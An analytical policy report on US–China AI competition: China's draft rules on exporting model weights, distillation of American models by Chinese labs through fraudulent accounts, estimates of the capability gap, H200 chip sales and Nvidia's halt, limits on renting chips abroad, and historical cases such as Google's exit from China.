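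The draft has not stopped Chinese releases so far. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that companies had to register certain transfers from the day the draft was published, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 at about the same time. According to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, an account linked to the state broadcaster assured AI companies that they could keep selling "as usual". Public consultation closed on 15 November, and the final rules have not yet been issued.

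The draft almost reverses the American approach of 2026. Washington's June order applied even to people who only used a hosted model, while its earlier control on exporting weights was not enforced and was later removed from the rules. The draft leaves hosted use alone and gives Beijing a say over the release of weights. This suits China, whose developers win foreign users mainly by giving models away, because releases can continue while the government keeps the power to stop a particularly dangerous one.

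Beijing's power to withhold Chinese models also affects how much an American refusal can achieve. Today a refused customer in a third country can usually download a Chinese model that is only some months behind. If Beijing began to hold back the best Chinese models, the customer would have to use an older one or find another American seller. American refusals would then hurt customers more and push fewer of them to up-to-date Chinese models.

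## Does withholding a model slow Chinese developers?

Withholding a model probably slows Chinese developers somewhat. They train partly on text generated by American models, and in November 2026 Z.ai's next flagship model was running late, partly because American developers had become better at preventing such copying. But safeguards against copying seem to have slowed Chinese developers more than bans on Chinese customers have. Copiers shut out of one American model have also switched to another, and the capability gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during 2026 even as the restrictions tightened.

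### Why a model's answers are worth copying

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents, which gives it broad knowledge and takes a huge amount of computing power. It then learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts many problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct solutions.

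Distillation helps most at the middle stage. Good examples are slow and expensive for people to write, but a stronger model can produce millions cheaply, including the reasoning behind each answer. The stronger model can also grade another model's attempts or invent problems for it to practise on. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Chinese developers used Claude in all of these ways.

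Some skills transfer much better than others when one model is trained on another's answers. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on the answers of its own R1 model, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, of which AIME is the harder, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each piece of text.

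| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student scored 95% as high as its teacher on MATH but only 69% as high on GPQA. A small model seems able to hold a method for solving problems but not a large stock of facts. The table somewhat overstates the effect of training on R1's answers, since the Qwen models could already do some mathematics.

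Copied answers also can't replace computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A copier still has to pre-train its model and then train it with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that copied data mostly gives a model a starting point and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning. It also argues that training on another model's attempts at that stage is harmful, because a model needs to learn from its own. The copier therefore needs researchers who can run this training, and American companies have an advantage there too, since they pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does after adjusting for the cost of living.

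Data is a partial exception. A developer that distills another company's model gets worked examples but not the raw text for pre-training. According to the blog Interconnected, whose author visited Chinese laboratories, one team had tried Chinese data suppliers and given up because the quality was poor. The author calls distillation "almost an act of desperation" for some laboratories, and probably a little lazy.

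### The accusations and the replies

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said the laboratories focused mostly on programming, software tool use and reasoning, and reached Claude through services that resell access, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

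Anthropic said it had high confidence in these attributions. It matched internet addresses and request metadata, and other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic traced requests to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity fitted the timing of its published product plans, and Anthropic detected that activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

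This is specific enough to be credible, but Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the counts. Anthropic also had a policy interest, since it argued in the same post that the copying strengthened the case for export controls on chips.

OpenAI gave the House Select Committee on China a similar account that month. It said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' answers automatically and had used intermediaries to get around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Google reported similar attempts against Gemini.

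Anthropic made its largest accusation in June 2026, against Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, reports more than 28.8 million alleged exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account. A busy programmer could easily match that, so no single account need have looked suspicious. SCSP stresses that these figures are Anthropic's allegations, not independently verified counts.

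The accused companies' side is largely missing. Anthropic's post contains no response from the three laboratories, and SCSP's entry on Alibaba mentions only the company's denial of a separate allegation about supplying chips. There is some independent evidence of the general practice, though. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train domestic rivals. Those documents don't confirm Anthropic's numbers or show that every user broke a seller's rules.

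Just Security acknowledges an obvious charge of hypocrisy, since American developers trained their own models on material scraped from the internet. That matters when judging whether copying is wrong, but it doesn't change how much copying helps Chinese developers.

### How much copying contributes

Anthropic thinks the rapid progress of these Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on American models. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, has called distillation part of the reason for China's speed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers achieve with domestic chips, staff and data from what they take from the United States, such as smuggled chips and answers copied through distillation. The paper singles out distillation because it plausibly has a large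 influence and is relatively easy to reduce.

Other researchers think access to American models matters less. Besides the argument from reinforcement learning, Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that good open models now serve as teachers too, which weakens the claim that Chinese developers need Claude or GPT. This argument is strong for a small developer that is far behind, but weaker for Moonshot, which already makes one of the best open models and can learn most from a better one.

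Epoch AI tried to measure in detail how much Chinese developers benefit from distillation. It notes that developers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude, which is roughly 7,700 tokens per exchange. If DeepSeek's exchanges were equally long, it got only about 1.2 billion tokens, so Claude is unlikely to explain much of its progress. OpenAI's models may have contributed more.

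Epoch AI concludes from patchy evidence that distillation might cut the computing power a developer needs several-fold, but probably doesn't make up for a tenfold disadvantage. One example is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it saved at most a factor of six in that case.

The number of months such a saving is worth depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If better methods cut the computing power needed to match a given model by a factor of four each year, a developer that saves a factor of three by copying gains about nine and a half months. This estimate is probably too high for MiniMax and Z.ai, because copying mainly reduces the cost of training the final model, and both companies spend much more on experiments. It also covers copying from all American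 models, so one company can remove only part of the gain by withholding its own.

The most direct evidence comes from Z.ai, which had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but missed that date, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation and said new American limits on renting chips could push the release into 2027.

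This evidence comes from an anonymous source, and GLM-5.5 is also hard to build because it has about four times as many parameters as GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released that same month. It is still the best sign that cutting off copiers slows them down. But OpenAI's safeguards get credit as well as Anthropic's, and OpenAI sells to Chinese-owned companies in Singapore, so a developer can fight copying without refusing customers because of their nationality. Refusing them may still help by removing some accounts that look legitimate.

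After Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down, many Chinese developers switched to copying Google's models, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. In the earlier calculation, the delay disappears when copiers send their requests to the remaining companies in this way. If the safeguards did cause Z.ai's delay, the switching was incomplete or slow.

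### How far behind are Chinese models?

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 at front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see. But K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, by scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that the model was at least four months behind, and most likely six. He thought it was "somewhat distilled", closer to the frontier in the later stages of training than in pre-training, and probably better on tests than in practice.

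The most useful regular estimates come from three sources. Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into a single index. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, runs its own tests and uses a statistical method that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis to measure the time between the first day a publicly available closed model reached a given score and the day the weights of a model with the same score became public.

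| Source | Models compared with the American frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026, from any country | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days |

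The table suggests that the gap shrank during 2026, but its figures come from different methods. Estimates of the gap as a percentage also fell. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, China Daily put it at 3%.

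The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 answered 91% of GPQA questions correctly, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI has never published, GLM-5.2 scored 42% against 78%. GPQA is now too easy to separate good models, and developers can train towards public tests. DeepSeek had presented V4 as roughly equal to GPT-5.4, but CAISI found it closer to the older GPT-5, The Decoder reported. To rule out mistakes in its setup of the Chinese models, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's own results on two tests. Estimates that rely on public tests therefore probably understate the gap.

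### Did the gap move after a refusal?

In September 2023, the gap between the leading US and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index was about 26 points, by SCSP's reading of the chart. OpenAI blocked its Chinese API users in July 2024, and in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, the gap was about 3 points. Anthropic announced its ownership rule in September 2025, and by that November the gap had grown to about 9 points. It was down to 5 the following summer, when Kimi K3 scored 158 and Fable 5 scored 163.

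These figures are not enough to conclude that OpenAI's refusal helped China or that Anthropic's hurt it for a few months, because measured lags jump whenever somebody releases a model and grow by a day every day in between. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though the model had not changed. The gap measured a month after a refusal would be very different depending on whether a Chinese release happened to fall just before or just after the measurement.

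A model also reflects work its developer did months earlier. Epoch AI uses three months as a rough figure for a training run, so a Chinese model that came out in November 2025 may have used answers its developer collected before Anthropic's rule. OpenAI's 2024 release of o1, the first reasoning model, probably also contributed to R1. Several laboratories followed o1 within months because they now knew that the approach worked, and refusing to sell a model doesn't keep that knowledge secret.

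The refusals also did not create a period without copying. Alibaba's alleged campaign began more than seven months after Anthropic's ownership rule, and OpenAI was still reporting attempts to get around its restrictions in February 2026. The before-and-after comparison therefore measures the effect of an imperfect ban, which might be close to zero even if a perfect ban would have a large effect.

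There is also no comparison group, because every Chinese laboratory faced the same refusals at the same time. American makers of open models, to which the country bans don't apply, are an imperfect substitute. On 3 December the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice Moonshot's lag. So being able to buy American models isn't enough to keep a developer near the frontier. But Moonshot's smaller lag could mean either that its engineers are very good or that it copied more, and the scores can't show which. SCSP makes the same general point about its chart, that "convergence does not establish causation."

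### Keeping a model from nearly everyone

A developer that refuses Chinese customers still offers its model to millions of other people, and copiers can pose as any of them. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which suggests that the country ban delayed its access by about a day. Copying is much harder when a developer keeps a model for its own staff or a few dozen vetted organisations, because a reseller can't set up thousands of accounts. Epoch AI notes that restricting access this way would make it hard for developers with less computing power to keep up by distillation.

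A company that withholds a model can still use it for its own research. If AI speeds up that work, the company's lead may grow without showing up in public tests. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached his index's scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could already be larger than the one in the table.

But withholding a model only denies copiers what they can't get elsewhere. CAISI's July 2026 assessment allows a rough comparison between Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was limited to selected organisations, and GPT-5.5, which was on general sale. GPT-5.5 scored higher on four of the nine tests, although several of the differences were small. Mythos was far ahead only at building working attacks from known software flaws, where it scored 57% against GPT-5.5's 41%. For most other purposes, a copier with access to GPT-5.5 missed little by not having Mythos.

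Evidence on hacking skills offers some support for limited release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the best American models ran code of their choice on the target, the most serious kind of attack, in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain this weakness. One plausible reason is that public versions of American models refuse such requests, which leaves copiers with few examples to learn from. This explanation predicts a larger gap in hacking than overall, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 only about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall.

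Kimi K3 is also a reason not to expect too much from limited release. According to Fortune (2026), analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Fable 5 until early 2027, but K3 appeared on 16 July. Because of the government's June order, Fable had been on sale for only about 18 days in total by then. Moonshot can hardly have trained a 2.8-trillion-parameter model on Fable's answers in that time. It must have relied on its own work, older American models or both, and withholding the newest model would not prevent a developer from using either.

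Limited release is also much more expensive than refusing Chinese-owned customers, which probably costs Anthropic a few percent of its sales. Keeping its best model off the market risks losing customers in every country who pay for the best model. They can move to another American developer, and copiers can use that developer's model instead. If rivals match Mythos within six to twelve months, as Anthropic expected, withholding it after that would lose sales without keeping much from Chinese developers.

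## Can chip sales cancel out a refusal to sell models?

Chip sales can undo a refusal to sell models, because a company with enough chips can run a free Chinese model or train its own. They probably did little to undo one in 2026. In January the United States began letting Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip powerful enough to train advanced models, but Beijing kept most of them out. Nvidia stopped shipping them in November, although Washington still allowed the sales.

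### What a refused customer can do with chips

Developers need chips to train a model, and anyone who runs the model needs chips to answer each request. Customers who buy hosted access therefore pay for both the model and time on the seller's chips. When ByteDance buys OpenAI's models from Microsoft, it also gets to use computers that it could not easily buy.

If half of the $1 billion a year that ByteDance spends at Microsoft pays for computing, and a chip like the H200 rents for $3 an hour, that half would rent about 19,000 such chips all year. Both assumptions are guesses, but they suggest that ByteDance would need thousands of extra chips to replace what it gets from Microsoft, even if the replacement model were free.

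For a company that only uses models, chips can partly replace hosted access. If it has plenty of chips, it can download a model such as Kimi K3 and lose only the difference in quality between that model and the withheld one. A refusal to sell models therefore hurts most when the customer can't get chips either, because it may have nowhere to run a downloaded model.

More chips speed up a model developer's own research. In the earlier delay calculation, the invented developer's own research had a rate of 0.4 a year, open releases by others added 0.2, and copying from three American companies added 0.2 for each company, for a total of 1.2. One company's refusal cut the total to 1.0 and lengthened the expected wait for an equivalent model from 10 months to 12. Extra chips would cancel this delay if they raised the rate of the developer's own research to 0.6. That takes 50% more chips if research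 speeds up in proportion to computing power, and 125% more if it speeds up only with the square root of computing power. Cancelling a refusal by all three companies would take between 2.5 and about 6 times as many chips as before.

A developer needs chips to train on answers copied from another company's model, so selling it chips makes copying more useful. A chip sale can therefore increase the damage done when a model seller fails to stop copying.

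### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after Washington tightened its chip controls in October 2023. The chip has less than a sixth of the H200's total processing performance, the measure used in American export rules (roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation). Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, during which Washington began to require a licence. The Trump administration agreed to allow sales that summer in return for 15% of the revenue, but by then Chinese regulators were questioning the chip's security and discouraging companies from buying it. Sales were about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift, a site that summarises earnings calls. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

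After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump then said he would allow sales of a better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. The bureau now reviews each licence application case by case, where before it presumed it would deny them. The seller has to show that American customers have enough of the chip and that the sale won't take factory capacity from American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples before export, and total shipments to China can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers. The chips are made in Taiwan and also incur a 25% tariff when they pass through the United States.

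The easier terms apply only to buyers in China. The rule keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, so the Bureau would consider an H200 sale to ByteDance in Beijing but would normally refuse one to ByteDance in Singapore. OpenAI does roughly the opposite with its models. It won't sell them in China but does sell them to Chinese-owned companies in Singapore.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. This was about 2% of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue for the quarter, near the low end of the 1.5% to 6% of sales that Anthropic may be giving up by refusing Chinese-owned customers.

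China could have imported far more H200s. About 600,000 were in Hong Kong in November because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports, while several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. If all ten approved buyers had received that many, and that quarter's $2.4 billion in licensed sales paid for exactly those chips, the price would be $24,000 each. At that price, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $14 billion, six times the licensed sales.

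### Why did Nvidia stop?

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and that its forecasts included none. She did not say why or whether the halt was permanent. This is a second case of a company refusing to sell to customers in one country although its government allowed the sales, but it involves chips rather than models.

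The most obvious explanation is the change of leadership. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, had resigned as chief executive the week before, following scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang had lobbied for months for permission to sell the H200. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the board's first chair, Harvey Jones, on "national security dynamics" that were changing Nvidia's market, and the company set up a board committee to oversee export controls. However, Kress's wording leaves open whether shipments stopped before Huang left. Nvidia had also turned away a risky customer under Huang, putting Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments quoted by Tang.

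Another possible cause is the rule on foreign data centres, which the Commerce Department issued the day before the call. The rule threatened a much bigger business than the H200 sales, which already needed licences and were not newly forbidden. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the investment bank Jefferies expected the rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion of data-centre revenue the following year. Licensed sales to China were running at about $10 billion a year. Nvidia now needs Washington's approval for many sales in Southeast Asia, so it has a reason not to antagonise officials over its smaller business in China. Those officials were also becoming less friendly. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release,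 and the Treasury secretary had just criticised the Commerce Department for acting too slowly on Megaspeed.

Weak demand explains less of the decision, because Chinese companies wanted more computing power and their own government held back the imports. Beijing's limits made the sales unreliable, which is a good reason to leave them out of a forecast but not to stop shipping whatever China would accept. My best guess is that new leadership and pressure from Washington explain the decision, and that Beijing's limits meant it cost little in lost sales.

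The halt may also have withheld very little so far. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the 600,000 chips there already count as exported, and Beijing can let them in whenever it likes. At about 100,000 chips a quarter, the pace implied by the $24,000 price, they would last a year and a half. AMD could also step in, since the January rule covers its MI325X on the same terms as the H200, including the cap of half the product's American shipments. The halt would matter much more if Beijing opened its market and the chips in Hong Kong then ran out.

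### Huang's case for selling and Amodei's case against

Huang argued that the United States gains when Chinese developers build on American hardware. On this view, developers who write software for Nvidia's chips will keep buying them, and a ban sends those customers and their money to Chinese chipmakers. At a trade show in Taipei in May 2025, he called the export controls a failure because they had given Chinese rivals motivation and government support while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from about 95% to 50%. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country". He also had a lot to gain from sales to China, which he had estimated could be worth about $50 billion a year to Nvidia, five times the recent pace of licensed sales.

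Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks chips are the biggest constraint on building very powerful AI and the easiest one for the United States to control. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he argued that building AI smarter than nearly all people would take millions of chips and would probably happen in 2026 or 2027. He thought China could smuggle tens of thousands of chips, but that well-enforced controls could stop it from getting millions. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that the critical period for powerful AI would probably fall within those years. He compared selling chips to China in order to spread American technology to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. Amodei has a commercial interest in restricting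 these sales, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who would use the chips.

They disagree partly about how soon the decisive advances in AI will come. Nvidia's influence over Chinese programmers would build up over a decade or more, while a chip adds computing power as soon as it is running. People who expect those advances within a few years will therefore care more about the computing power, and people who expect slow change may prefer the influence.

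Beijing's behaviour weakens both Huang's argument and Amodei's. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that China would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. If so, American sales can't prevent the result Huang feared, because the Chinese government protects its chipmakers whether or not Washington restricts exports. But the same policy means that permission to sell the H200 has so far given China much less computing power than Amodei feared. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* makes Amodei's point more moderately, arguing that H200 sales give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have and so help it build better models, which is certainly true of the chips that got through.

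### Can Huawei fill the gap?

Chinese chipmakers' 41% share of their home market in 2025 doesn't show whether they could replace Nvidia, because that share would rise if Nvidia sold fewer chips, even if Huawei's output stayed the same.

Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, is not far behind Nvidia's H200 in peak performance. At its peak, it performs about 780 trillion operations a second, against 989 trillion for the H200, and reads data from memory about two thirds as fast. Developers who switch to it also have to rewrite software built for Nvidia's chips. Still, Chinese chips are good enough to train a serious model, as Meituan showed with LongCat.

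The quantity is a bigger problem. Bloomberg News reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main chip, the 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. About as many H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, each about a quarter more powerful than a 910C. If Huawei met its plan, Beijing was leaving idle more computing power than a year's production of 910Cs would provide.

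Huawei is also falling behind Nvidia in total output. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations forecast in December 2025 that, even on aggressive assumptions, Huawei would produce about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Nvidia's best chips were improving quickly, while Chinese factories lacked ASML's most advanced machines. The forecast is a year old, and Huawei may have done better since.

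A chip seller that refuses a customer is harder to replace than a model developer that does. A million customers can download Qwen the day after Anthropic turns them away, and the millionth copy costs Alibaba almost nothing, but Huawei has to manufacture every chip. If its factories are already at full capacity, a refusal by Nvidia would at first raise only Huawei's prices. Its output would rise later, once the extra profit had paid for new factories. Until then, the customer would go without chips unless AMD or a smuggler supplied them.

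But Chinese developers can also rent computing power, so they have not had to depend only on the chips Huawei can make or Nvidia is allowed to ship to them.

### American chips outside China

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent American chips in another country even when it could not legally buy them. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security repeated in guidance that sellers needed a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. But a Malaysian data centre that was not Chinese-owned could buy the chips and sell time on them. Megaspeed rented out chips in Southeast Asia in this way, and the Institute for Security and Technology calls remote access a path of least resistance around the controls.

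Chinese developers seem to have made heavy use of rented chips abroad. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Grace Blackwell, a newer Nvidia product that Washington bans from China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told the site that the training may have happened in data centres abroad. It is unclear what evidence supports "every", and training on smuggled chips would leave the same signs. If the report is broadly right, rented and smuggled chips helped Chinese developers more than the H200 did.

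The November rule is meant to close this route. Its stated aim, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), is to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. According to Morrison Foerster, sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 760 H200 chips, at about 15,800 units each. The limit applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined, and to the combined total of data centres that are linked to work as one.

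Below the limit, a developer could still run a model for a modest number of users or adapt an existing one, but could not train a frontier model. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, the model R1 is built on, took 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, which is about as fast as the H200. The same run would take about five months on 760 chips, and the largest Chinese models of 2026 need far more computing power than V3 did. A company could also spread its rentals over several unconnected data centres. This would work for answering customers' requests, but poorly for training one large model.

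Like Anthropic, operators now have to work out who ultimately owns each customer, but they also risk prosecution under export law.

The rule also affects buyers with no connection to China. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Commerce Department considers more likely than most countries to let chips reach China. Companies with American headquarters are largely exempt, so Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian firm can. This may strengthen American control over who uses the chips, but it also gives local firms a reason to buy from other chipmakers.

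American chips can also help Chinese models spread in these countries. If an American developer refuses to serve a Chinese-owned firm in Brazil, the firm can run Qwen on rented Nvidia chips. The United States then earns money from the hardware, while a Chinese model gains a user. Chip limits could prevent some of this, but they would rarely affect a small firm, which needs little computing power.

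The November rule makes American hosted models more valuable to large Chinese companies, because buying access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft is one of their remaining ways to use many American chips. Refusing to sell them models would have more effect now than when they could rent thousands of chips in Malaysia. But the rule might also give Microsoft more customers, and more reason not to refuse them.

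The full effect will take some months to appear. Data centres that were already providing Chinese companies with computing power above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue.

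## What happened when other companies refused foreign customers on their own?

Google, Polaroid, Microsoft and the Danish drug maker Lundbeck each refused a foreign customer, or a foreign government's demand, without an order from their own governments. Chinese internet users, the South African government and an Israeli intelligence unit soon had another supplier or got the product through the refusing company's own distributor. American prisons had much more trouble after Lundbeck refused them, because hardly anyone else made the drug and other companies then refused too. Even a quick replacement could be worse than the original, and several studies suggest that Chinese researchers produced less after losing Google.

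### Google's search engine in China

Google opened a search site for mainland China in 2006 and agreed to hide results that the government banned. In January 2010 it disclosed that hackers in China had attacked it and that outsiders had been reading the Gmail accounts of human rights activists. On 22 March it stopped censoring and sent mainland visitors to its uncensored site in Hong Kong, as it explained in *A new approach to China* (2010). It kept its researchers and sales staff in the country and still wanted Chinese users, whereas Anthropic does not want Chinese-owned customers.

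Chinese officials found the redirect unacceptable, and Google feared losing its licence, according to JURIST's *Google to stop redirecting China users to unfiltered Hong Kong search engine* (2010). At the end of June Google replaced the redirect with a page where users had to click a link to reach the Hong Kong site, and kept its licence.

Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine, gained market share almost immediately. The research firm Analysys International estimated the shares below, apparently by revenue. The figures come from AFP's *Google loses out in Chinese search engine market* (2010) and Search Engine Watch's *In China, Baidu Continues Search Market Domination Over Google* (2011).

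| Period | Google | Baidu | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 35.6% | 58.4% | 6.0% |
| January–March 2010 | 30.9% | 64% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2010 | 24.2% | 70% | 5.8% |
| April–June 2011 | 18.9% | 75.9% | 5.2% |

Between 2009 and mid-2011, Baidu gained 17.5 points of market share, slightly more than the 16.7 that Google lost. Under the proportional rule for diversion, Baidu would have gained 91% of Google's lost business, which is close to what happened. *US Technology Companies Should Keep Operating in China* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, argues that if American companies did not serve the Chinese market, Chinese companies would, with no net change in jobs or sales. Google's experience fits the sales part of that prediction.

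The refusal may not have caused the whole shift. SHINE's *Google loses market share to Baidu* also reported an estimate by the consultancy iResearch that Google lost only 2.2 points in the second quarter of 2010, a third of the drop that Analysys found. Baidu was also growing fast before the refusal took effect. Its net profit more than doubled in the first quarter of 2010, according to testimony to the USCC (2010), which advises the US Congress on China, and Google's censored site was open for all but the last nine days of that quarter.

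Google's revenue in China rose even as its market share fell, because the search market there grew by about 60% in the year to mid-2011. By Analysys's figures, Google's revenue there went from about 650 million yuan a quarter to 810 million. If it had kept its 2009 share, it would have earned about $110 million more a quarter, a little over 1% of its worldwide revenue. Analysts at Analysys expected Google to recover once it had its licence, but its share kept falling.

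### What Chinese researchers lost

Baidu could replace Google for most everyday searches, but it was much worse at finding foreign information. The online appendix to *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* demonstrates this with a search for an American patent number. Google returned pages about the patent, while Baidu treated the number as a parcel-tracking code on one attempt and a sum of foreign currency on another.

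Hussinger and Palladini (2024), in *Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation*, estimated how much this mattered to economists. They chose economics because it needs no expensive equipment, so a change in output is more likely to reflect access to information. They compared 1,141 economists at mainland universities with 1,004 in Hong Kong and Taiwan, before and after 2010. The two groups had followed similar trends until then, but afterwards the mainland economists' output fell by about 28% and their citations by 30% relative to the other group, counting a shared paper as a fraction of one. For the average economist, this came to 0.08 of a paper and two citations a year.

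Economists with foreign co-authors, who had another way to hear about new work, had smaller losses of 20% and 22%. The quarter of economists whose earlier papers had attracted the most citations lost the most, nearly 40% on both measures.

I doubt that losing Google explains the whole fall. It appeared in 2011, the first year after the change, although economics papers take a long time to write and publish. Hussinger and Palladini suggest that authors struggled to answer referees' last questions on nearly finished papers. That could have delayed some papers, but 28% is a large fall to explain that way. They also found no effect on the small group who had published in the leading journals, which they attribute to slower reviewing there.

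It is also unclear when mainland users lost Google. Hussinger and Palladini cite an account in which Beijing blocked the Hong Kong site on 30 March 2010, a week after the redirect began, and describe reaching Google's results from the mainland as excessively difficult after June. But in *Google and China*, the advocacy group Human Rights First retracted its finding that Google's new arrangement impeded Chinese users, and said the government was censoring certain results. Google's 18.9% share in mid-2011 also suggests that many people could still use it. The study therefore measures the combined effect of Google's decision and Beijing's interference. If access was only somewhat worse in 2011, something else probably contributed to the fall.

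Kong, Lin and colleagues (2022) compared companies that had cited foreign patents before Google left China with companies that had not, and found a large and lasting fall in the number and quality of the first group's patents. In a check that uses 2012 as the dividing year, results in their appendix imply that the first group's patenting fell by about 29% relative to the second group's, and citations to its patents by about 38%. The same comparison among independent inventors shows a fall in patents of only about 2%.

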